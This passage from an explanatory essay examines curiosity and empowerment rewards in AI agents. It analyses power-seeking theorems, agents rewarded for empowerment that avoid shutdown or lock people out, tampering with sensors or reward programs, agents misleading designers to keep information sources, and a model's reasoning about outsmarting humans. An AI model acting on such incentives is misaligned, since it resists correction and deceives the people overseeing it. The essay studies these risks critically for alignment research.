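The same problem affects the finding that entropy rises quickly and then levels off while empowerment keeps growing. Lidayan and colleagues interpret this as a search first for novelty and later for control. But the pattern also appeared in the agents, and none of them was rewarded for empowerment. The calculation treated untried actions as uninformative, so a player's empowerment score could grow just because the player had tried more things.

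Data on individual choices provide better evidence. In a 2023 study by Brändle and colleagues, people playing *Little Alchemy*, a game about combining elements, preferred actions that opened up more possible actions later. A stronger test would vary how much control each option offers while keeping novelty and usefulness the same. The star machine task came close to this when participants chose a machine to play with, and the children showed no preference for control.

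### Control as a means to other goals

For alignment, the worry about rewarding control is that an agent might seek power over things its designers want to control themselves. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, showed that this can happen even without a reward for control. They define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve different goals:

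POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect under R starting from s, and the average is over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front converts the total into a reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off robot can only stay off, so its power is 1/2. If it can move to either of two rooms and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine rooms, its power is 0.9.

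The theorem relies on swapping rewards between outcomes. Suppose a robot can end up permanently in one of three conditions: switched off, in room 1 or in room 2. If a reward function makes being off best, swapping the rewards for "off" and "room 1" gives one that makes staying on best. Of the six ways to assign three different rewards to the three conditions, two make being off best and four make staying on best. With nine rooms, staying on is best in nine-tenths of the assignments.

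Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Since being switched off is usually one outcome among many, optimal agents tend to avoid it. The result depends on several conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe which one it is in.
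- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- It maximises average reward over unlimited time, without discounting the future.
- The environment has the necessary symmetry, so that one set of outcomes really does contain a copy of the other.
- "Most" reward functions means most rearrangements, with each one counting equally.

Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, among others, have attributed fears of power-seeking machines to anthropomorphism. The theorem addresses part of this objection because it derives the tendency from the structure of the environment, without assuming human-like instincts. But it doesn't show that any particular system will seek power. Designers don't choose rewards by rearranging them at random, and they can give a high reward for switching off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements are more likely than others in practice, and they only conjecture that agents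 will gather resources at the expense of others.

Another objection is that real agents are never optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument to a wide range of other decision procedures. The extended argument relies on being able to redirect the procedure towards different outcomes by changing some parameter, such as the reward. It doesn't require optimality, but it still counts how many parameter settings lead to power-seeking, so it doesn't establish which settings training will produce.

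### Control as the goal itself

An agent rewarded for empowerment has a direct incentive to avoid being turned off, without any such counting argument. Once it is off, all its actions lead to the same state, so its empowerment is 0 bits from then on. It gets more reward in any state where its actions can still change what happens.

Suppose an agent gets a task reward of 1 for finishing a job, after which it switches off. It also gets 0.05 per step for each bit of empowerment. With γ = 0.99, standing at lever B forever is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, so the agent does best by never finishing. Finishing would give more reward only if the weight on empowerment were below 0.01.

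People can also reduce an agent's empowerment. Suppose a person using the same box reverses lamp B one time in ten, just after the agent pushes the lever. If the agent can't predict when this will happen, the effect is the same as the loose wire's, and the agent's empowerment is 0.53 bits. The agent could recover the missing 0.47 bits by learning to predict the person or by locking the person out. These are Gopnik's two ways of gaining empowerment, and both earn the same reward.

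A designer could reward the agent only for control over certain outcomes, such as the lamps in a sealed test box. That would limit what the agent gains from controlling anything else, but it would also make empowerment much less appealing as a general motive for learning.

### Rewarding control for someone else

Another response is to reward an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment instead of its own. The assistant then only needs to know how to keep the person's options open, not what the person wants. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which this reward produced helpful behaviour, and others in which minimising a person's empowerment produced hostile behaviour.

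Those experiments involved one agent and one person, but Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. In their simulation, a user and a bystander walk around a five-by-five grid towards changing goals while an assistant moves boxes that may block their way. They measured effective empowerment over three steps, and counted the bystander as disempowered by the assistant if the bystander had less of it over time than with an assistant acting at random.

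They prove that this happens when the assistant often chooses actions that help the user at the bystander's expense, and the bystander's losses outweigh any gains elsewhere. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, so the experiments matter more. The researchers trained assistants on 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities. Some assistants maximised the user's empowerment, while others inferred the user's goal and helped with that. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

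| What the assistant could do | Maximising user's empowerment | Inferring user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

No assistant was rewarded for harming the bystander. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander began trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant left in place because the user never needed that corner.

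Whether the trapped bystander counts as disempowered depends on the comparison. The measure compares the assistant with one acting at random, which would sometimes have moved the box, so leaving it in place counts as disempowerment. The bystander would have lost nothing compared with having no assistant. The percentages don't show how much empowerment bystanders lost.

An assistant rewarded for the user's empowerment did less damage than one that inferred the user's goal, especially when the assistants had more abilities. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. They calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, and they think this gave the empowerment-rewarded assistant less to gain from freezing the bystander. An assistant with a more accurate model of the bystander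 might behave differently.

They also tried rewarding the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where an assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander, the new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. The researchers weighted the two people equally and acknowledge that the method doesn't determine whose control should count for more. The assistant must also know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic when there are many.

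## Specifying a reward when curiosity is part of it

The designer of an assistant that affects two people has to decide how much each person's control should count. A designer who adds a curiosity reward also has to decide how much it should count against the task reward. There is an argument that curiosity makes this kind of decision much harder:

1. A task reward scores what happens in the world.
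2. A curiosity reward also depends on what the agent already knows, so the score for the same event changes as the agent learns.
3. A designer who adds a curiosity reward is therefore specifying a way of learning, and has to foresee where that learning will lead.

### How far the argument holds

Most task rewards depend only on the state of the world. An agent gets the same reward for reaching the exit of a maze on its hundredth visit as on its first. The game Crafter is one exception, since it rewards an agent only the first time it completes a subtask such as chopping wood. A designer can handle such a case by adding a list of completed subtasks to the state.

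The same device works for curiosity in principle. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes a task as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the state includes everything the agent has observed so far. A curiosity reward then becomes an ordinary reward on a much larger set of states. But it is harder for a designer to read what a neural network has learned from a million steps than to read a list of completed subtasks.

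Most curiosity rewards, including surprise, novelty, information gain and learning progress, change as the agent's knowledge changes. Empowerment is a partial exception because an agent's actual control over its next state doesn't depend on what the agent knows, though its estimate of that control does.

The conclusion is a matter of degree, because fixed rewards also lead to behavior their designers did not foresee, as a bicycle experiment described below shows. But a designer can check a fixed reward by listing situations and working out the reward for each. To check a curiosity reward this way, the designer also has to guess what the agent will know when it reaches each situation.

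A bad guess matters more because curiosity doesn't always lead to useful knowledge. Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information as the increase in reward an ideal agent can expect from what it has observed. Exploring an empty part of a maze has positive value because it leaves a smaller area to search, but watching a noisy television has none. This value depends on the task, and a curiosity reward guides an agent well to the extent that it tracks that value.

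### An exit and a source of noise

Suppose an agent stands next to a source of noise that pays a curiosity reward of 0.1 per step for as long as the agent watches. An exit 50 steps away pays a task reward of 10 and ends the episode. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the two are worth

- exit: 10 × 0.99^50 ≈ 6.05
- noise: 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

An agent that maximises the total therefore never leaves, and never plans to leave later. Watching for one more step and then going to the exit is worth 0.1 + 0.99 × 6.05 = 6.09, slightly more than going now, and the same is true at every later step.

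A more patient agent would not necessarily do better, because it would discount both the distant exit and the endless noise less.

| Discount factor | Value of the exit | Value of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 3.64 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 6.05 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 9.51 | 100 |

With these rewards, the noise yields a higher discounted return than the exit at every discount factor. The exit would yield more only if 10γ^50(1 − γ) exceeded 0.1, and it never rises above 0.073.

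Two copies of the same program with the same reward can also behave differently if they start in different places. At γ = 0.99, the exit and the noise are each worth 10 on arrival, so the agent goes to whichever is closer. If it started 10 steps from the exit and 40 from the noise, it would go to the exit and do its job.

A designer has several ways to fix the example:

- Raise the reward for the exit above 16.5. This requires knowing roughly how far away the exit is, since at 500 steps the reward would have to exceed 1,500.
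- Lower the curiosity reward below about 0.06 per step, which may leave the agent too little reason to explore.
- End every episode after 200 steps. The agent then watches the noise for 150 steps and reaches the exit just in time, so the job gets done as late as possible.
- Make the curiosity reward fade, for example as 0.1/√n on the nth step of watching. The agent then collects two payments and leaves.

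The last of these, which looks the most attractive, depends on the agent running out of things to learn. Rewards for learning work in a similar way. An endless corridor where every step opened a new room worth 0.1 would again be worth 10 to the agent, even if it contained no noise, so solving the noisy-TV problem would not solve this one. *Goal Hijacking*, an undated blog post, describes this case, in which the novelty reward works as intended but the world is very large. The post distinguishes it from reward hacking, in which an agent exploits an error in the reward.

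The calculation describes an agent that has found the best policy for its reward. Real agents often don't find that policy, which sometimes benefits the designer. Some of Burda and colleagues' agents learned to reach the goal of a maze despite the television in it, but a better learner with the same reward might not have reached the goal.

### Added rewards that leave the best policy alone

Adding rewards to guide an agent towards a task is called reward shaping, and it caused problems long before anyone applied it to curiosity on a large scale. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting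 point, earning a reward on part of every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards can't have this effect. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which works like height on a map. Moving from s to s′ then earns the added reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that climbs collects a reward, but it has to pay the reward back when it comes down. For an agent that starts in state s₀ and visits s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total is

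(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every term except −Φ(s₀) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The added rewards therefore sum to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so they can't change how policies rank.

Suppose the source of noise has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has 0. An agent that steps up to the source earns 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. Each step it stays earns 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05, and if it stays forever, these losses, once discounted, cancel the 4.95 it gained. If it leaves, it loses 5 at once. The potential can draw the agent to the source but gives it no reason to stay there.

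The theorem guarantees that the same policies are best with and without the added reward. Because the added total is the same for all policies, nearly best policies also stay nearly best. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment, apart from rescaling the original reward. If the designer knows something about the environment, more kinds of change may be safe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set for any given task.

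This guarantee only preserves the best policy for the task reward, so any mistake the designer made in writing that reward remains. It doesn't cover what the agent does before it has found that policy. When an episode ends after a fixed number of steps N, the term γ^N·Φ(s_N) also remains in the sum. An agent could then gain by finishing in a state with a high potential, unless the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero.

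The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. The ideal potential would equal the total reward the agent can expect from each state, but a designer who knew that would already have solved the task. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) tested the method on a humanoid robot and found that it barely sped up learning. The method's advantage was that its results depended much less on the size of the added rewards, which is useful when nobody knows the right size.

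### Extending the guarantee to curiosity

A potential in Ng and colleagues' theorem depends only on the state of the world, so the theorem generally doesn't cover curiosity rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have commonly used these rewards despite knowing that they can change the best policy.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to convert curiosity rewards into a potential-based form. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the agent collects its curiosity reward during an episode, and the method subtracts all of it at the last step. In two small grid worlds, one with a locked door and one with a cliff, the conversion kept the agent from settling on an inferior policy and could speed up training.

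The method takes back the curiosity reward at the last step of an episode, so it needs the episode to end. In the exit-and-noise example without a time limit, an agent that stays with the noise never reaches a last step and keeps all the curiosity reward it collects. Lidayan and colleagues also object that taking back the whole reward treats what the agent learned as worthless once the episode ends, when it still has some value.

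Their own method defines the potential φ on the agent's whole history h, so φ can measure how much the agent has learned. The added reward at step t is γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1}). They prove two results about it.

One result applies when a designer searches for a good learning algorithm instead of a good policy. An added reward is guaranteed to leave the best learning algorithm unchanged, whatever the environment, if and only if it has this form. The best algorithm is the one that earns the most task reward on average over a known range of environments, including the reward lost while learning.

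The other result applies to an ordinary agent learning one task. It requires a potential that never falls and has an upper limit, so the potential must eventually almost stop rising. Since the added rewards cancel within an episode except for the potential at its end, a policy can then gain almost nothing by raising the potential further. Therefore, for any margin ε, after some point in training the best policy for the combined reward falls short of the best policy for the task by less than ε.

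Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. An agent with this potential tried more levers than one without it, and still ended up pulling the correct lever at every step. An agent given a bonus for varied behaviour over its last 10 pulls kept alternating between the correct lever and others, because the bonus never ran out.

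They also built a small version of the noisy-TV problem with eight states in a row. The task reward was at one end, and the "television" was an action that switched the agent at random between two states near the other end. With a large enough weight on surprise, the agent reliably learned to watch the television and earned almost no task reward. They then replaced surprise with two potentials. One measured how unfamiliar a state was to a fixed model, and the other measured the best accuracy the agent's world model had reached on a fixed set of examples. With these, the agent learned the task and explored better than it did without any curiosity reward.

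This shows that the conversion can work, but the researchers wrote the familiarity model by hand and chose the examples, which is easy with eight states. They suggest refreshing both periodically in a larger world. But the potentials must stay fixed within an episode, and the examples must stay the same until the agent's accuracy levels off.

The test in the mountain-car environment was more realistic. A car in a valley has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other, and it loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. When the researchers added a reward for distance from the bottom, the car went farther at first but then learned to avoid the goal so it could collect more of that reward. Using the distance as an ordinary potential removed the bad incentive but didn't help the car learn. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far worked best, because it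 helped the car reach the goal sooner without changing the best policy.

The guarantee for ordinary agents doesn't always hold. The proof assumes that all episodes are equally long, so if one ends early, the agent must receive all the remaining added rewards at once. The theorem also sets no limit on how long training may have to continue before the guarantee applies. Most importantly for a self-directed learner, the potential must have an upper limit. The number of levers tried can't exceed 100, but the number of facts an agent can learn in an open-ended world may have no limit it will ever reach.

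These results weaken the third step of the argument. A designer who uses a suitable potential can know that learning will end near the best policy without foreseeing the path it will take. The designer still has to worry about that path, since an agent can break something with lever 37 long before it settles on the right lever.

### Agents that can alter what they see

So far, the agent could increase its reward only by acting on the outside world. A capable agent might also interfere with its sensors or with the program that computes its reward. *Goal Hijacking* treats this as the most direct way for an added reward to displace a task. An agent that can set its curiosity reward to R_max, the largest value the program allows, gets β·R_max/(1 − γ) without exploring anything.

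Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed the problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined ideal agents, each with access to a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that the agent can program to change what it observes. They compared four kinds of agent:

- A reward-seeker receives its reward as part of its observations. It programs the box to show the highest possible reward at every step.
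- A goal-seeker judges from its observations whether it has reached a goal. It programs the box to show the goal.
- A prediction-seeker wants to predict its next observation correctly. It programs the box to show the same thing forever, which amounts to building its own dark room.
- A knowledge-seeker wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It does not settle into using the box.

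The knowledge-seeker declines because the box can only hide information from it. Suppose the agent programs the box to show a lit lamp. Every hypothesis about the real lamp then predicts the same observation, so seeing it rules out none of them, and the box becomes another lever A. The agent might try the box a few times to find out how it works, but after that it learns more by looking at the world directly.

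Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment can change. Under reasonable conditions, the reward-seeker then behaves like an agent whose only task is to survive. Once it has the box, the main remaining threat to its reward is that someone will alter its program.

This advantage of rewarding knowledge depends on how the designer measures knowledge. Ring and Orseau's environments were deterministic. If the box contained a source of random numbers, an agent rewarded for improbable observations would use it to make its own noisy television, while one rewarded for information gain would soon stop using it.

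The argument also assumes that the agent evaluates its plans by what it would really learn, which a trained agent may not do. Learning Progress Monitoring, for example, computes its curiosity reward by subtracting one number from another. If training teaches an agent to care about the resulting number, and the agent can write to the memory that holds it, the agent can raise the number without learning anything. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker can interfere only with its observations and the world, not with the formula it uses to judge them.

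An agent that doesn't deceive itself may still deceive others. It has reason to keep its own observations accurate, but its designers' observations matter to it only if they affect what it can learn. If the designers were about to remove one of its sensors, the agent could preserve a source of information by misleading them.

### The proposal to make an AI maximally curious

In each case so far, curiosity was meant to help an agent learn a task. Elon Musk has proposed making it an AI's main goal. He launched the AI company xAI in July 2023 with the stated aim to "understand the universe" (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*). Musk presented this as a safety plan as well as a scientific ambition.

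The reasoning is roughly as follows. An AI that wants to understand the universe will want to learn about everything in it. Human civilisation is one of the richest things to learn about, and humanity, in Musk's words, is "just much more interesting than not". Destroying humanity would remove an irreplaceable source of information, so the AI would want people to survive and would want to see what they do next.

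The plan has some attractions. It doesn't require anyone to decide whose morality to program into a machine, a question Musk raised at the time. He also worried about what some call the Waluigi effect, in which training an AI towards a set of values makes the AI easy to flip to the opposite values. And a curious AI would need accurate beliefs, which could make it less prone to some errors.

Scott Alexander replied the same month on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He liked the spirit of the plan but argued that nobody knew how to make it work, and that it would go badly if it did. He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies seldom fare well as a result.

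Some of Alexander's objections concern what a curious AI would do with people. It might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might learn all it can about happy people and then move on to something else. It might also decide that the efficient way to study humans is to dissect a few thousand, scan the rest and run simulations. And if it found some other creature more interesting, it could replace people with that creature.

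Other problems arise in training. Suppose a company rewards an AI whenever it acts curious, and the AI searches for lost cities and studies distant moons. Many different goals would produce this behaviour. One is to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which the AI might achieve most surely by removing all the atoms. Another is curiosity only about things that already exist, which could give the AI a reason to stop people from having children.

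Alexander also suspected that for most formal definitions of curiosity, some boring thing, such as random noise, would satisfy the definition better than people do. The agents drawn to lever C and to the screen of random pictures support this. Rewarding agents for information gain would remove their attraction to noise but not to trivia.

Finally, a company can order an obedient AI to be curious and later order it to stop, but an AI with curiosity as its final goal would have no reason to stop when told. This objection assumes that companies can build an AI that reliably follows orders, which Alexander also considered an unsolved problem.

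### Musk's replies

Musk defended the plan in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asked why an AI would choose humans over the other things it could make from the same atoms. Musk answered that both the scale and variety of intelligence matter. He argued that eliminating humanity would only slightly increase the number of robots, and that an AI that already has a great many identical robots would learn almost nothing from a few more.

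This is a good answer if the robots are identical, because most measures of curiosity give little value to another copy of something familiar. But Patel had asked about more interesting alternatives, and a million different kinds of robot would not have that drawback. Patel suggested that the AI might keep humans on Earth and make those robots as well. Musk replied that people would not control anything so much more intelligent than they are.

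Patel also objected that good physicists had worked for the Nazi and Soviet governments, so an AI could be rigorous about physics without having good aims. Musk replied that people trapped in such a system may not believe in it even though they do science within it. That may explain some of the physicists, but it doesn't establish the link the plan depends on between wanting to know the truth and caring what happens to people.

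When Patel asked how xAI would stop its models from cheating in training, Musk proposed testing their designs in the real world, since a model can't fake a physical result, and building tools to trace a model's mistakes to their origin. Patel pointed out that a model could be right about physics and still lie to people about what it had done. The tracing tools might catch such lies, but they would be just as useful for an AI with some other goal.

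Musk called the plan the best goal available and said that trying was better than not trying, but he did not claim it was certain to succeed. Alexander proposed working first on getting AIs to follow orders, and choosing a final goal only after people understood the problem better. If Musk is right that nobody could keep control of a vastly superior AI, there is reason to doubt Alexander's proposal, but a mistake in the AI's goal would also be harder to correct.

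### Whether xAI still holds the view

In October 2026, Musk still named the pursuit of truth, together with curiosity about everything in the universe, as the most important principle for aligning an AI. He did so in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, which Huxiu published in an edited Chinese translation as *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). He added that the threat to human survival has not gone away.

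However, the plan is no longer Musk's only proposal. In the same interview, he suggested that leading AI companies let their rivals test new models before release, which IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* (2026) also reported. He had also told Patel that he intended to stress to Grok, xAI's model, that it should not forget to expand human consciousness, a reminder that an AI would not need if it valued humanity purely out of curiosity.

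It is less clear what the principle means for the work of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Musk's statements show what xAI's founder believes, but they don't describe a curiosity reward or any other method for making Grok curious. The methods he described to Patel were realistic tests and debugging tools. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, a critical commentary on that interview, adds that the former members of xAI's safety team have left, and that Musk responded by saying safety is everyone's job there.

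### Whether being interesting protects anyone

According to Huxiu, Musk expects a superintelligent AI to treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, marking out their territory and otherwise leaving them alone. But curiosity has led people to perform medical experiments on chimpanzees as well as to watch them in the wild and set up reserves for them. The animals in a reserve are protected because some people also care about their welfare.

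An agent without that concern might destroy a town to gain more information. Suppose it seeks only information and discounts future information by a factor of 0.99 per day. If it watches the town, it learns 1 bit a day indefinitely, a discounted total of 100 bits. If it runs experiments that yield 20 bits a day for ten days but destroy the town, the discounted total is 191 bits, so it runs the experiments.

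A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.999, does not destroy the town, because watching it is worth 1,000 bits and destroying it only 199. The strongest version of Musk's argument is that if people keep doing new things, and nothing else can supply the same information, an agent that looks far enough ahead has a reason to keep them alive. Orseau and colleagues' ideal knowledge-seeker similarly avoids situations in which it would have nothing left to learn.

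But this gives the agent a reason to protect only the source of information, not the individual people in it. Suppose the patient agent could experiment on a tenth of the residents, gaining 15 bits a day for ten days, and still learn 0.9 bits a day from watching the others. That plan is worth about 1,049 bits, more than leaving everyone alone. The agent would also have no reason to prefer a happy town to an equally informative miserable one, or to keep the real town if a simulation could provide the same information with fewer resources. For the agent to reject such plans, its designer would have to give some weight to the residents' welfare, which means making some of the moral choices that the proposal was supposed to avoid.

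## Agents that set their own goals and training tasks

An AI that followed Musk's plan would decide what to study. Some existing agents do this on a small scale by choosing their own goals or writing the problems they train on.

### Choosing goals in a simulated medium

In *The Artificial Experimentalist*, Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) built an autotelic (goal-setting) agent called CARL. It experiments on Lenia, a simulated medium that can produce lifelike patterns.

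Lenia is a grid of cells, each with a value between 0 and 1. At every step, each cell takes a weighted average u of the values around it and changes its own value by 0.1·φ(u), where

φ(u) = 2·exp(−(u − μ)² / 2σ²) − 1

A cell grows fastest when u equals μ, gaining 0.1 per step. It shrinks when u is more than about 1.2σ from μ.

Some patterns, called solitons, hold together under this rule. The best known, the orbium, glides across the grid until something disturbs it. Adding a patch of random values can change the orbium's direction, dissolve it, turn it into a different soliton, or make it grow into a pattern that fills the grid.

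CARL learns where and when to make such disturbances. At the start of each episode it samples a goal, such as a direction for a soliton to move. At each step it observes the grid and raises or lowers a few cells, Lenia's rule updates the grid, and a reward function scores the result against the goal. Most earlier methods for exploring such systems set up a starting pattern, ran the whole simulation and looked at the outcome. CARL found stable solitons more often than simpler search methods under many versions of Lenia's rule. It also learned to steer existing solitons with few changes. A person can also choose the goals, giving directions while the trained agent guides a soliton through a maze.

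The researchers wrote both the generator that produces CARL's goals and the function that scores them, so they could know what kinds of outcome CARL would try to bring about, but not how. It is harder to foresee what an agent will practise if it writes its own problems.

### One model as teacher and student

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on programming problems that the models wrote themselves. Engineers who use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning usually collect thousands of problems with known answers. Zhao and colleagues instead had a single model act as both a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which attempts them.

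Each problem has a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might double a number and add 1, with 3 as the input and 7 as the output. There are three kinds of problem:

- In *deduction*, the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- In *abduction*, the solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that would produce it.
- In *induction*, the solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes a program that must also work on inputs it has not seen.

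For deduction and abduction, a round of training works like this:

1. The proposer sees some of the model's past problems and writes a program and an input that differ from them.
2. Python runs the program to get the output. The system rejects the problem if the program fails, uses packages that could damage the computer, or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The solver attempts the problem several times, and Python checks the answers.
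4. Reinforcement learning updates the model using the rewards from both roles.

The researchers supplied one example to start with, a program that returns its input unchanged.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at each problem.

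| Successful attempts | Solve rate s | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 |

A problem that the solver always or never gets right earns no reward. The highest reward, 0.875, goes to a problem solved once in eight attempts, although Zhao and colleagues write that problems of moderate difficulty earn the most.

Their description fits better once chance comes in, because a very hard problem will often defeat all eight attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected reward over n attempts is

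(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, this peaks at 0.65 when p ≈ 0.26 and is only 0.07 when p = 0.01. With 64 attempts, the best value of p falls to about 0.06, so the number of attempts determines how hard the model's problems should be.

The reward also gives the proposer little reason to use noise. Suppose it writes a program that, like lever C, returns 0 or 1 at random. The two runs disagree half the time, and the proposer then gets −1 for an invalid problem. When they agree, a solver that guesses is right about half the time, which earns the proposer about 0.5. The average reward is −0.25, so the proposer would do better to write something else.

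### What the models learned

Zhao and colleagues' main experiments used small open models from 2024, so the scores are now of historical interest. The table compares their best 7-billion-parameter model with others of the same size. The scores are averages over three coding and six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Problems collected for training | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
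| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before training | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1, trained on code | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained on maths | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero, trained mainly on maths | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The Absolute Zero model had the best overall score, although some models trained on maths problems beat it at maths. Its maths score rose by 15.2 points even though it had practised only on code, compared with an average of 0.65 points for models trained on code problems that people had collected. Larger coding models gained more from Absolute Zero, with overall improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 points, less than it gained from a rival method that used collected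 problems.

"Zero data" refers only to this stage of training. The models had already learned from a great deal of human writing and code.

Learning to choose problems made only a small difference. When the researchers prompted the proposer as usual but trained only the solver, the overall score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell further, to 43.8, when they stopped showing the proposer past problems that its new ones had to differ from. In this experiment, a varied supply of checkable problems mattered more than rewarding the proposer for difficulty.

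Zhao and colleagues also report what they call an "uh-oh moment". While reasoning about a problem, the trained Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The team found several worrying passages like this from that model, and warn that they did not work out how to manage a self-improving system safely. A few passages don't establish that the model had such an aim, or that self-training caused them. To test whether self-training was the cause, researchers would need to compare how often such passages appear before self-training, after it, and after ordinary training of the same length.

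### Rewards that evolve

*Absolute Zero* let the model write its own problems but fixed the rule for rewarding them. *Habitats* (2026) lets the reward functions evolve too. It keeps a population of reward functions, trains an agent on each, and scores every agent under every reward function. An agent may score higher under a reward function than the agent that trained on it. The system selects survivors based on whether they dominate a niche.

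*Habitats* compares the agents' lists of scores to check that the agents aren't all becoming alike. The distance between two agents is 0 if their scores are identical, and 1 if they score (1, 0) and (0, 1) under two rewards. The average distance measures how varied the population is, but it can rise without any agent becoming more useful to people.

### Hard problems that teach little

Zhao and colleagues describe their proposer as seeking problems that maximise the model's learning progress, but its reward depends on how often the solver succeeds now, not on whether practice improves it. Suppose the proposer writes a program that swaps letters in a list forty times and asks for the final order. The solver follows the right method but makes errors in three quarters of its attempts. If practice does not reduce the errors, each new list still earns the proposer a reward of about 0.65. The two-run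 check does not reject these tasks, because the program always gives the same output and only the solver is unreliable.

A stricter reward could measure how much the solver improves, but it would need extra training and testing for each problem. Like other rewards for learning, it also would not favour useful skills over useless ones. The gains in maths show that many of the model's problems taught it something useful, but not what share of them did.

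The same model sets the problems and solves them, but it doesn't gain by failing on purpose, at least if both rewards count equally. A wrong but well-formatted answer earns the solver −0.5, so at a solve rate of s the solver's average reward is s − 0.5(1 − s). Adding the proposer's reward of 1 − s gives a total of 0.5 + 0.5s, which is 0.625 at a solve rate of 0.25 and 1 when every attempt succeeds. Without the penalty for wrong answers, the total would be 1 at every solve rate above zero, and the model would lose nothing by failing most of the time.

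### When no program can check the answer

This method needs a reliable checker, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues chose code. No program can check whether advice is wise or an essay is good. An agent that trained itself on such tasks would have to rely on judgement instead, and the easiest judgement to get is its own.

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on rewards it gave itself. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, AI risk and moral dilemmas. After each answer, Zhong asked the model to give itself a reward from 0 to 9, without providing any criteria. Training then favoured answers that scored better than the model's other answers to the same prompt. The model got no direct reward for choosing a high number, only for naming a valid one.

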